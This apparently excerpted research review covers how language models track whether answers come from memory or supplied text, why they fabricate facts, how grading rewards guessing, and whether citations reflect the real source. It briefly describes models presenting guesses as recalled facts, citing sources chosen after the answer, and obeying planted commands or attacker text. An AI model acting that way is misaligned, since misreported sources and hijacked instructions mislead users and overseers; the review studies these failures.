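### Grounding scores for recent models

Grounding benchmarks test whether an answer stays within the supplied text. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Google, 2025) reports separate scores for grounding, stored knowledge, and answering with a search tool. The scores below are percentages, with margins of error of about 1.5 to 3 points.

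| Model | Grounding | Stored knowledge | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor on stored knowledge but 5 points lower on grounding, so more stored knowledge evidently does not make a model's answers follow supplied text more closely. By March 2026, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.2%, only two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's earlier score.

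Since 2023, Vectara, a retrieval software company, has published a ranking of models by how often they add unsupported statements when summarizing a document. A separate model trained to detect such statements checks the summaries. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, describe how the ranking works and note that models frequently add unsupported information or contradict the supplied text, even when that text is relevant. Vectara later replaced its documents with a larger and harder set. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) gives rates from May 2026 of 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than all three.

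Good scores on such benchmarks do not guarantee that a model will follow a document that conflicts with its memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score in the table, yet it did badly when Kourani and colleagues altered its documents, reverting to what it remembered. OpenAI's o3 scored only 36.2% for grounding on the FACTS benchmark, but it followed the altered descriptions better than Gemini did. "Grounding" apparently covers at least two abilities, which are not adding to a document and not replacing what it says with remembered information.

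The benchmarks also cannot show where an unsupported sentence came from, because a true fact recalled from training and an invented one both count against the model. Researchers have to look at the model's activations to distinguish them.

### Probing for the source of an answer

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) used conflicts between memory and supplied text to test whether a model's activations show which source it is using. They first recorded how the model completed a statement, for example about Elvis Presley's citizenship. They then gave it a false version, in which Presley was a citizen of Japan, and had it complete the statement again. They labelled the new answer as read if it was "Japan" and as recalled if it matched the model's original answer.

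Their four models had between 1.3 billion and 8 billion weights. For each group of relations, such as geography or employment, the researchers trained a probe on the other groups and tested it on that one. The best probe identified the source correctly 87% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It read the activations at the words that express the relation, such as "is a citizen of". Probes on the first token of the prompt performed at chance, as they should, because the false information comes later.

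However, every prompt contained a contradiction, so these probes might have detected how the model resolved it. If so, we can learn little from them about ordinary questions, which contain no contradiction.

#### How AttriWiki separates recall from reading

Boer and colleagues removed the conflict by making only one source available at a time. They built their dataset, AttriWiki, from 20,000 Wikipedia pages for Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, which each have 7 or 8 billion weights.

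For each passage, GPT-4o mini chose up to three names of people, places or other entities. The researchers then tested whether the target model knew each name without seeing it in the passage. They used three kinds of prompt: a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the name, a direct question, and the passage cut off just before the name. They counted a name as known if the model produced it in response to any of these prompts.

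When the model being studied knew a name, GPT-4o mini removed every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to recall it. When the model didn't know the name, GPT-4o mini left it in and removed a different name, so the model had to read it from the passage. Each passage ended with a phrase such as "The author of the novel is named" to prompt the model to produce the name. This yielded between 24,000 and 27,000 examples per model without human labeling.

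The main probe combined the activations h₁ to h_L from all the model's layers into a weighted average before classifying them:

h̄ = α₁h₁ + … + α_Lh_L

Training set the layer weights α along with the probe's other numbers. Boer and colleagues scored the probe with macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines precision P, the share of the probe's verdicts for that class that are right, with recall R, the share of the class that it finds:

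F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The researchers kept examples from the same Wikipedia article together, so no article appeared in both training and testing.

| Model | Words alone | First token of answer | Last token of name | SQuAD | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
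| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first three score columns give F1 on AttriWiki, with the better of the two text-only classifiers under "words alone". The score at the first token is more interesting for tracking because it means the activations indicate the source before the model has written the name. The probe relied most on layers somewhat past the middle of the network. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network improved the results by only about a point.

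The last two columns show accuracy on question sets that were not used to train the probe. SQuAD questions come with a passage that contains the answer, and Boer and colleagues removed the questions that the model could answer without the passage. WebQuestions has no passages. A crude test for whether the prompt contains a passage would have scored 100% on both sets, so the probe's scores are less impressive than they look.

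#### Checking for shortcuts

Boer and colleagues therefore paired questions the model could answer from memory with unrelated passages. A probe that detected only the presence of a passage would have classified the answers as read, but this one classified 92% of them as recalled. It might still have been detecting whether the fact was familiar to the model, since every recalled name in AttriWiki was a familiar one. But when the researchers supplied relevant passages for familiar facts, the probe classified 87% of the answers as read. Neither the presence of a passage nor the familiarity of the fact can explain both results.

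A harder test placed the correct answer, word for word, in an unrelated passage. The probe's accuracy fell to 72%, so it had partly relied on whether the answer appeared in the text. The small neural network scored 54%, close to guessing, so its slight advantage on AttriWiki had probably come from this shortcut.

The 92% figure fits poorly with Cheng and colleagues' finding that unrelated text usually displaces a known answer. The two studies used different prompts and measures. Cheng and colleagues looked at whether the model kept its stored answer, whereas the probe's classification covers wrong answers as well as right ones. Even so, a model's resistance to irrelevant text in one set-up may not carry over to another.

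#### Wrong sources and wrong answers

The researchers also found that answers were more likely to be wrong when the model appeared to use the wrong source. When the model knew the fact and the passage was irrelevant, answers that the probe classified as read were up to about 70% more likely to be wrong than those it classified as recalled. If 20% of the recalled answers were wrong, for example, up to about 34% of the read answers would be. When the model did not know the fact and the passage contained it, answers classified as recalled were only about 30% more likely to be wrong than those classified as read.

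That 30% is surprisingly low. The models had failed to recall these facts, so nearly all answers that really came from memory should have been wrong. Either the models got most of these questions wrong even when answering from the passage, or some answers that the probe assigned to memory came from the passage.

The comparison also does not show that using the wrong source caused the errors. A confusing question could lead a model both to use the wrong source and to answer badly. Many answers were wrong even though the model had used the right source, because a model can misread a passage or recall a fact incorrectly, and even a perfect source probe would miss those errors.

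### How a model switches between sources

Researchers have also tried to trace both kinds of knowledge through the network. Much of this work concerns attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, found that the heads carrying recalled facts were largely different from those carrying facts read from the supplied text. When two facts conflicted, both persisted through the layers. When several sources agreed on a fact, its signal accumulated, and the size of that signal determined how much the fact influenced the answer.

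*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) disputes such a sharp division. It found that the same heads can carry both memory and context, superimposed. If so, switching off a "memory head" could also remove information from the document. In both accounts, the model can hold both answers at once, which leaves the question of what determines which one it gives.

#### One direction that sets the balance

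Minder and colleagues looked for the model's choice between memory and supplied text. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on prompts that gave a false statement, such as that London is the capital of France, followed by a question and an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. They counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model, in this example, answered "Paris" when told to ignore the context and "London" when told to listen only to it.

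They then copied the outputs of certain attention layers from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. Changing layers 12 to 16 was enough to flip the answer. But the answer from the context became likely only after layer 24, so the model seemed to select a source before retrieving its contents.

If the choice is that simple, a single direction in the activations might represent it. The researchers trained such a direction u, a list of numbers with length 1, at layer 16. They could then replace whatever the activations h contained along u with a fixed amount c:

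h′ = h − (u·h)u + c·u

The term (u·h)u is the part of h that lies along u, so everything else in h stays the same. The model tended to answer from the context with c set to 6 and from memory with c set to −6. With no instruction in the prompt, it got 83% of pairs right this way, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction.

The direction also worked in the ordinary version of Llama, which had not learned the task. With the direction and no examples, that model got 73% of pairs right, far more than with instructions alone. Versions of Llama that separated the two instructions more clearly along this direction also performed better, with a correlation of 0.91. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 and Mistral.

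These results show that the model uses the direction. But the direction represents a policy for which source to follow, and does not necessarily record where an answer came from. It also worked better when the model could copy the answer from the text than when the text supplied only a step in a calculation. Minder and colleagues left open whether the same direction affects how models follow instructions. This matters for the strong version of the thesis, because if turning the direction towards memory also made a model less likely to obey planted commands, the two failures would share at least one control.

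#### Limits of a single direction

One direction may be too simple when memory and text do not directly conflict. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, point out that the two can also support or complete each other. A single number can show which source has more influence, but not whether both contribute a great deal or neither does. They therefore trained two directions, one for each source, and measured the activations along both at every token of the explanations that models wrote for their answers.

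Explanations with hallucinations aligned strongly with the memory direction, while faithful ones drew on memory and the supplied text more evenly. Reducing the memory component also reduced the hallucinations. This suggests that unsupported statements can look like recall inside the model. But the researchers did not show that the models had stored these facts, so the direction may pick up any text written without the document's help, whether remembered or made up.

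Steering has been less effective on other material. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) studied models that write code, where the prompt may describe a newer version of a programming tool than the one in the model's memory. Changing activations improved control over which version the model used by at most 12.6% over a random baseline. The benefit depended on the model's size, the kind of task and the direction of the change.

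Experiments with images show more precisely how one source can override another. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three models on pictures whose objects they could count correctly. When a prompt asked a model to describe four waterlilies in a picture of three, the model often described a fourth. The three models followed the false number between 43% and 64% of the time. Disabling three to ten attention heads in each model reduced that rate to between 1% and 10% and raised correct counts to at least 70%. Disabling randomly chosen heads had little effect. The prompt conflicted with a picture rather than a memory, but the models clearly had the right information and a copying mechanism overrode it.

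### Where the tracking fails

The lack of source labels explains little of this. In most of these experiments, the document was clearly separate from the question. A model also does not need a label to distinguish a passage in its context from information stored in its weights if its activations already differ between reading and recall. The probes suggest that they do differ, at least in small open models answering short factual questions.

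The failure therefore seems to lie mainly in how models use the source. Experiments with strict instructions independently support this view. When Li and colleagues told models to use only the supplied text, unwanted corrections fell by about half, and Kourani and colleagues saw a similar drop. A model that could not separate the text from its own knowledge should gain little from an instruction to prefer one of them. The instruction may merely have encouraged copying, but Minder and colleagues could move models both towards the text and away from it.

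Models that restored a name or redrew a process also usually gave the user no sign that they had departed from the document. If they had pointed out the discrepancy, the user could have decided which version to keep.

Some of these errors are misjudgments of reliability rather than failures of source tracking. A model may correctly attribute "Nur-Sultan" to the guide and "Astana" to memory, and still wrongly treat the guide as more up to date.

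The evidence for a failure of use is also split between two groups of models. Researchers have probed and steered models with at most 9 billion weights, but they tested the largest models in these studies, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, only on their answers. The larger models respond to strict instructions as the explanation predicts, but these experiments have not yet shown that they register the source internally before overriding it.

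## Whether an invented fact is an error about its source

The hardest objection to the thesis is that a model has no source to lose track of when it states a fact that neither its context nor its weights contain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The command that Comet obeyed had an author whom a better system could have identified as a stranger, but the wrong birthdays came only from the model.

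A defender of the thesis can reply that the dates did have a source, the model's own guesswork, and that the model failed to detect that its weights had supplied no date. The people who remembered hearing that a spy burned a document made the same kind of mistake, because they had supplied the detail themselves.

The reply works only if noticing a failed retrieval differs from being unsure whether an answer is true. The two usually occur together, but not always. A model with no record of Kalai's birthday retrieves nothing, yet it can rightly be 99.7% sure that the birthday is not 3 July, since 364 of the 365 possible dates are other days. A model that has read a popular myth thousands of times can retrieve it perfectly and still say something false. A correct guess at the birthday would still be a fabrication, because nothing supported it.

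To support the reply, researchers would have to find a signal inside models that tracks whether a claim was retrieved rather than whether it is true, and show that models fabricate when this signal is missing or wrong.

### Signals for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2. They had the model complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest.

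To search the activations, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a list of activations x as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Training keeps most of the amounts a at zero, so each direction, or "feature", tends to correspond to something a person can recognise. For each of the four kinds of entity, the researchers scored every feature by how often it was active on known names minus how often it was active on unknown ones. They then picked the feature whose lowest score across the four kinds was highest, which ruled out features that respond only to, say, athletes. They picked a feature for unknown names in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

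The best features were in the middle layers. The unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan", the invented film "20 Angry Men" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". It was active more often than the known-name feature on 283 songs released after the model's training data ended.

#### Turning the features up and down

To find out whether the chat version of the model uses these features, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations at the end of the name and after the question:

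x′ = x + αd

The researchers tried this on 100 questions about unknown entities. When they turned up the unknown-name feature, the smaller Gemma declined almost all of them, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent details about "Wilson Brown", a made-up player it had declined to discuss before. When they changed the weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, refusals dropped sharply.

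The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1. The added direction was also about twice as large as the activations, so the experiments are better evidence of what the features can do than of how much effect they have in normal use.

Whether the model recognizes a name also affects its recall of facts about that name. Some attention heads retrieve these facts, and they attend more to familiar names. Turning up the unknown-name feature weakened this attention even for known names, so the model had less information to use.

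These features track retrieval more closely than truth, because the researchers defined "known" by what the model could recall. But the features apply to names rather than individual facts. A player counted as known if the model could recall two things about him, even if it couldn't recall the one a user might ask for. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) traced recognition to single neurons in the early layers, each associated with one entity. It found candidates in seven models, but clear and consistent effects on recall mainly in one, Qwen2.5-7B.

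Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for a feature that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The best one, in an earlier Gemma chat model, scored 73.2 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. In ordinary text, this feature was active on reports that the cause of a fire was still under investigation or that a man's condition was undisclosed. It therefore seems to represent missing information of any kind, including facts that aren't on record anywhere. That looks more like general uncertainty than a record of failed recall.

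The smaller Gemma was also poor at reporting what it knew. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

### How a familiar name leads to an invention

In 2025 Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active for almost any question in the chat format, and the model answers only if other features suppress them.

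The researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name unfamiliar to the model. It responded that it was sorry but could find no record of him. Asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball", because features for familiar names had suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Without the chat format, it named a sport even without this activation, continuing the start of a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball".

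The default fails when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined. The error seems to arise as follows:

1. The name "Andrej Karpathy" activates features for familiar names.
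2. These features suppress the "can't answer" group, so the model begins an answer instead of an apology.
3. Later layers draw on what the model associates with Karpathy. They find deep learning, but no particular paper.
4. The model still has to give every possible next token a probability, and the title of a well-known deep learning paper comes out high.
5. The title enters the context as part of the reply, in the same form as a title the model had really recalled.

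Experiments support the first two steps. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the familiar-name features strongly enough, the model declined the question about Karpathy too. The third step is an inference from the wrong answer and from the attention heads that Ferrando and colleagues studied in other models. Anthropic's account of the circuit is also incomplete. The researchers had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get clear effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

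This kind of fabrication fits the thesis best. The model usually knows facts about a familiar name, and here it responded as if it knew the one fact it lacked. People make a similar error when they assume that a memory is real because it is vivid. But Anthropic's researchers leave open whether the circuit reflects deeper knowledge of what the model knows or only a guess, based on the name, about what it is likely to know. If it is a guess, the model never registered a failed retrieval, so it could not have lost track of one.

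The source probes from earlier experiments cannot show whether an invented fact is an error about its source. Boer and colleagues trained theirs to classify each answer as recalled or read, with no third class for an answer that was neither.

### Competing memories and missing memories

Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, offer one account of both fabrication and conflicts between memory and supplied text. They compare the model's activations to a point moving through a landscape in which every learned fact forms a basin. A question about a known fact sends the point into the right basin. If the prompt contradicts the fact, the prompt pulls the point away while the basin pulls it back, and the answer may be garbled. If the model never learned the fact, there is no basin and the point drifts. In every case, the last layer turns the point's position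 into a next token, often with high confidence.

To measure this, the researchers averaged the model's final-layer activations over several phrasings of a question about each learned fact, which gave a centre mᵢ for fact i. For a new question x with activations h(x), they defined the margin as the distance to the nearest centre:

δ(x) = minᵢ ‖h(x) − mᵢ‖

A small margin should mean that the model is recalling something, and a large one that it is making something up.

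#### The test with invented codes

Liang and colleagues needed facts whose origin was certain, so they made up 1,600 labels, such as E000417, and gave each a five-digit code. They then trained small sets of add-on weights for Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, to memorise the codes.

Training with 53 different phrasings and placing the add-on weights in the model's feed-forward layers let the model recall every code under any phrasing. But the model could no longer read codes from its prompt, and when the prompt supplied a code for a label, it never gave that code back correctly. When the supplied code contradicted a memorised one, the model got the first digit of the memorised code right about 77% of the time, but by the fifth digit it was close to chance. Its entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token, hardly changed from digit to digit, so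 the model was about as confident in the garbled digits as in the correct ones.

Before this training, the model correctly declined to give codes for labels it didn't know, but afterwards it made them up. Margins were below 32 for memorised codes and above 104 for invented ones, so a cut-off between the two caught every invention and rejected no correct answer. An entropy cut-off strict enough to catch every invention would have rejected 99.5% of the correct answers.

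Many of the invented codes matched codes the model had memorised for other labels. These matches were 17 to 21 times as common as chance would predict. Only about 16% of the matching codes belonged to the label with the nearest centre, and Liang and colleagues attribute the rest to a general bias towards producing codes seen in training. Most of the matches may therefore not be source errors, in which a real memory is attached to the wrong label.

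#### Doubts about the account

The margin alone barely separates a conflict, where a competing basin exists, from a fabrication, where the basin is missing. When the prompt contradicted a memorised code, the margin was about 102, almost as large as for labels the model had never seen. The nearest centre belonged to the right label in 96% of the conflict cases, which is evidence that a basin existed.

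The researchers also tested the model without add-on weights on 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents. The margin separated right from wrong answers perfectly, scoring 1.00 where 0.5 is guessing, while entropy scored 0.62. The margin's result is much weaker than it looks, because the researchers built the centres from the facts the model got right. Every correct answer had a centre made from that fact and no wrong answer did, so a near-perfect score was almost guaranteed.

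Results were weaker on new material. Distances to the centres for capitals scored 0.17 on questions about languages, far worse than guessing, and 0.53 on continents. A small network trained on capitals to estimate the margin scored 0.89 on languages and continents combined, so the activations may well contain some general trace of successful recall. In the experiments with codes, the margin's score also depended on how the model had learned the codes. When training used only one phrasing and at least 400 labels, the score fell to roughly chance for most versions of the add-on weights.

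In a related experiment, the margin did not reliably separate known from unknown labels until layer 24 of 36, and it worked best around layers 28 to 30. Liang and colleagues argue that this is too late for the model to change which source it draws on. Ferrando and colleagues found that name recognition appears earlier, in the middle layers. Perhaps name recognition determines whether a model answers, before there is any sign of whether the fact is there. That would explain the Karpathy error, but the two groups measured their signals in different models.

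Even if the account is right, it does not extend to hijacked instructions. It places fabrication and knowledge conflicts in the same landscape but attributes them to different causes, and it includes nothing to explain why a model would carry out a command.

#### Confident mistakes in larger models

Liang and colleagues found that a simpler safeguard, using the model's own probabilities to flag high-entropy answers as unreliable, works less well as models grow. They tested models on 1,500 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights got 1,234 wrong, and about four of those wrong answers (0.3%) were given with near-certainty. The version with 14 billion weights got 480 wrong, but about 100 of those (21%) were given with near-certainty.

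They explain the trend by the gap between the raw scores of the two leading tokens. If Δ̄ is the average gap on wrong answers and c is the gap at which an answer counts as near-certain, the near-certain share C of the errors is approximately

C = exp(−c/Δ̄)

For the largest model, c was 4.75 and Δ̄ was 3.01, which gives 21%. Training widens the gap for both familiar and unfamiliar questions. The formula fitted 12 models with up to 14 billion weights, which are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

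### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues explain fabrication in terms of the facts a model can learn and how developers grade the model, without referring to sources.

#### Facts that appear once

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. It can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model that never read a person's birthday can only guess it.

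Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that, roughly,

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging

If a model has never seen a person's birthday, it can only guess whether a given date is correct, so it will misjudge about 50% of the time. Nearly every date it writes will be wrong.

To estimate how many such gaps a model has, they borrow an idea from Alan Turing. If birdwatchers have seen many species exactly once, there are probably many more they have not seen at all. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is an estimate of how often the model will face a question whose answer it never saw. With s for that share, their bound on the model's error rate is

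error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. δ measures calibration, or how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. It is not the margin δ from the previous account.

Suppose 20% of 100 million training examples are birthdays that appear only once, and the model is perfectly calibrated. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. This holds even if every statement in the training data is true. The earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2023) contained a similar bound but did not cover prompts or the answer "I don't know".

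The bound does not make fabrication inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never invent anything. But it would be badly calibrated, and pretraining pushes models towards good calibration.

#### Grading that rewards a guess

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests work against this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of an answer can then expect

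0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points

from guessing, and 0 from abstaining. It should always guess, however unsure it is. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose telling the model in the question how confident it must be to answer. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

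p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score for an answer the model is 20% or 80% sure of. (The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

| Required confidence t | Cost of a mistake | 20% sure | 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
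| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of its own research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. If one point were added for each correct answer and subtracted for each mistake, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4, both below the zero a model would score by never answering.

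The example shows how grading can hide fabrication, but not that grading caused it, since the two models differ in other ways. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala calls the research "entirely theoretical".

#### Where confidence comes from

The incentive account explains a good deal without appealing to source tracking. It explains why models invent birthdays for obscure people but rarely get Einstein's wrong, and why search does not cure fabrication, since a guess can still earn points when the search finds nothing. It also suggests why a model might have an internal signal that it doesn't know the answer and not act on it, since acting on it lowers the score under right-or-wrong grading.

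The arithmetic takes the probability p as given and doesn't explain how a model arrives at its confidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered for Karpathy and declined for Batson, apparently because Karpathy's name was more familiar. A penalty for mistakes sets how confident a model should be before it answers, but a model whose confidence rests on the wrong cue will still answer the wrong questions. Better grading and better signals of recall therefore seem to complement each other.

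This gives the thesis a smaller role in explaining fabrication. To avoid false statements, a model needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be true. Whether it recalled the answer is useful evidence, but so are the number of possible answers and how well the answer fits other facts. If fabrication involved nothing more, it would be a problem of uncertainty, and source tracking would be just one way to reduce it.

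Users sometimes need to know where a claim came from, as well as how confident the model is. Suppose a nurse asks for the usual dose of a rare drug. A model might recall the dose from a guideline or infer it from similar drugs, and be 90% sure in both cases. The nurse would want to check the inferred dose more carefully. The grading scheme treats the two answers alike because it scores only whether they are right. Training with penalties could therefore produce a well-calibrated model that still presents inferences as recalled facts. This kind of fabrication is an error about the source.

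### Rates for recent models

Published rates for 2026 models vary with what a test counts as a fabrication. *When the Text Is Silent* (November 2026) asked three models whether they recognised public figures and invented names. They recognised nearly all the real people, and were right about whether those they recognised were alive 95% to 97% of the time. But GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash also claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of the invented names as specific people. Such a claim resembles the first step in the Karpathy error, but it does not yet invent a fact about the person.

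These models also reliably matched slightly misspelled names to the right people, whereas "Michael Joordan" had activated Gemma's feature for unknown names. Tolerating misspellings is useful, but it may make some invented names look familiar.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models with web search turned off. One set of 2,925 questions described a scientist in terms that fitted two candidates, then added a fact that ruled one out. A typical question might describe a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and give Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the candidates. In the version that gave only the candidates' names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting.

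A second set of 500 questions covered everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Gemini chose wrongly in 3.6% of cases, GPT in 8.8%, Claude in 16.2% and DeepSeek in 36.4%. Since the researchers designed both sets to provoke errors, these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The questions also forced a choice between two options, so they do not measure how often models abstain. The SimpleQA abstention rates come from 2025 models and are a poor guide to current ones.

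In many of the errors about scientists, the model could answer the relevant factual questions correctly when Hu and colleagues asked them separately. A strong association, such as the one between relativity and Einstein, appears to have outweighed this knowledge. Premise 4, that a model mistakes its own guess for something it recalled or read, does not cover such cases, because the model had the right information but did not apply it.

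## Citations and tracing claims to documents

Citations are the main way models report their sources to users. Several research groups have trained models to cite better, which allows a direct test of premise 6. If better source tracking reduces fabrication, those models should also make fewer unsupported claims.

### Supporting a claim and causing it

A citation can name a document that supports a claim, which researchers call corroborative attribution. It can also name the document that led the model to make the claim, which they call contributive attribution. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with a model that has to name the capital of Germany and has a document stating that it is Berlin. If the model reads the answer in that document and cites it, the citation is right in both senses. If the model recalls "Berlin"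 from its weights and then looks for a document that agrees, it may produce the same citation, but the citation is then right only in the first sense, because the document did not lead the model to its answer.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document was in the context, supports the statement and influenced it. They call it post-rationalization when a model settles on an answer first and finds a source afterwards. A passage can also cause a claim without supporting it, as when a model misreads the passage and writes something false.

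In the Berlin example, an unfaithful citation does little harm, since anyone who opens the document will learn that Berlin is the capital. The harm is greater when the evidence is mixed. A model that has already settled on an answer may cite the one passage that agrees with it and ignore three that don't. The reader would assume the model had weighed the documents, when it had only searched them for support.

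### Removing text to find the cause

The simplest way to test whether a passage caused an answer is to remove it and see whether the model still gives that answer. This works badly when two passages contain the same fact, because the model can use the other one. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead remove many sentences at once. In each trial, their software keeps or drops every sentence at random and computes the probability p that the model would write its original response. After a number of trials it fits the formula

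log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_dv_d

where d is the number of sentences and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stayed in and 0 if it didn't. The weight wᵢ estimates how much sentence i contributed. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 trials were enough to find the two sentences mainly responsible among 98.

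Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that these weights help a model check its own statements, improve its answers when it works from only the most relevant sentences, and reveal text that an attacker planted to control the response. One tracing method therefore helped with both false statements and planted text, which fits the middle version of the thesis. But the tracing happens outside the model, after it has responded, and finding planted text does not stop the model from acting on it. The answers may also have improved simply because the model had less text to read.

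Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used a similar idea to train a model. Let R be a statement, C the whole context and E the sentences that the model cites. A good citation should be necessary, so that R becomes less likely without E, and sufficient, so that R stays likely with E alone:

necessity = log P(R | C) − log P(R | C without E)

sufficiency = log P(R | E) − log P(R | C)

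Adding the two gives the reward:

reward = log P(R | E) − log P(R | C without E)

Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.4 with only the cited sentences and 0.05 without them. The reward is log 8, or about 2.1. The statement that Berlin is the capital of Germany might have a probability of 0.95 in both cases because the model learned it in training. The reward would then be zero even if the citation fully supported the statement.

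The researchers started from a version of Llama 3.1 that others had fine-tuned to cite. For each statement, they sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward, then trained the model to prefer these over its original choices. Citation F1, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 73.8 to 77.9, and to 79.1 when they again kept the best of the trained model's samples. Answer correctness barely changed, from 69.6 to 69.8. This shows that a model can learn to report its sources more accurately while its answers stay about as good as before, but it is a weak test of the thesis because the preferred and rejected responses differed only in their citations.

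Removing documents can also expose problems in citations that look perfect. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model correctly answered that Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited exactly the two documents that human annotators had marked as evidence. But removing one of the cited documents made little difference, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the citations.

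### Citations that follow the wording

To test for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters built for retrieval, answer questions with citations. They then copied a short phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into another document and asked again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the researchers had picked it at random. The rate was 57% for relevant documents that the model had not cited before, and 55% for those it had cited for something else.

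In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights and added a control without planted text. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of this answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the episode summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

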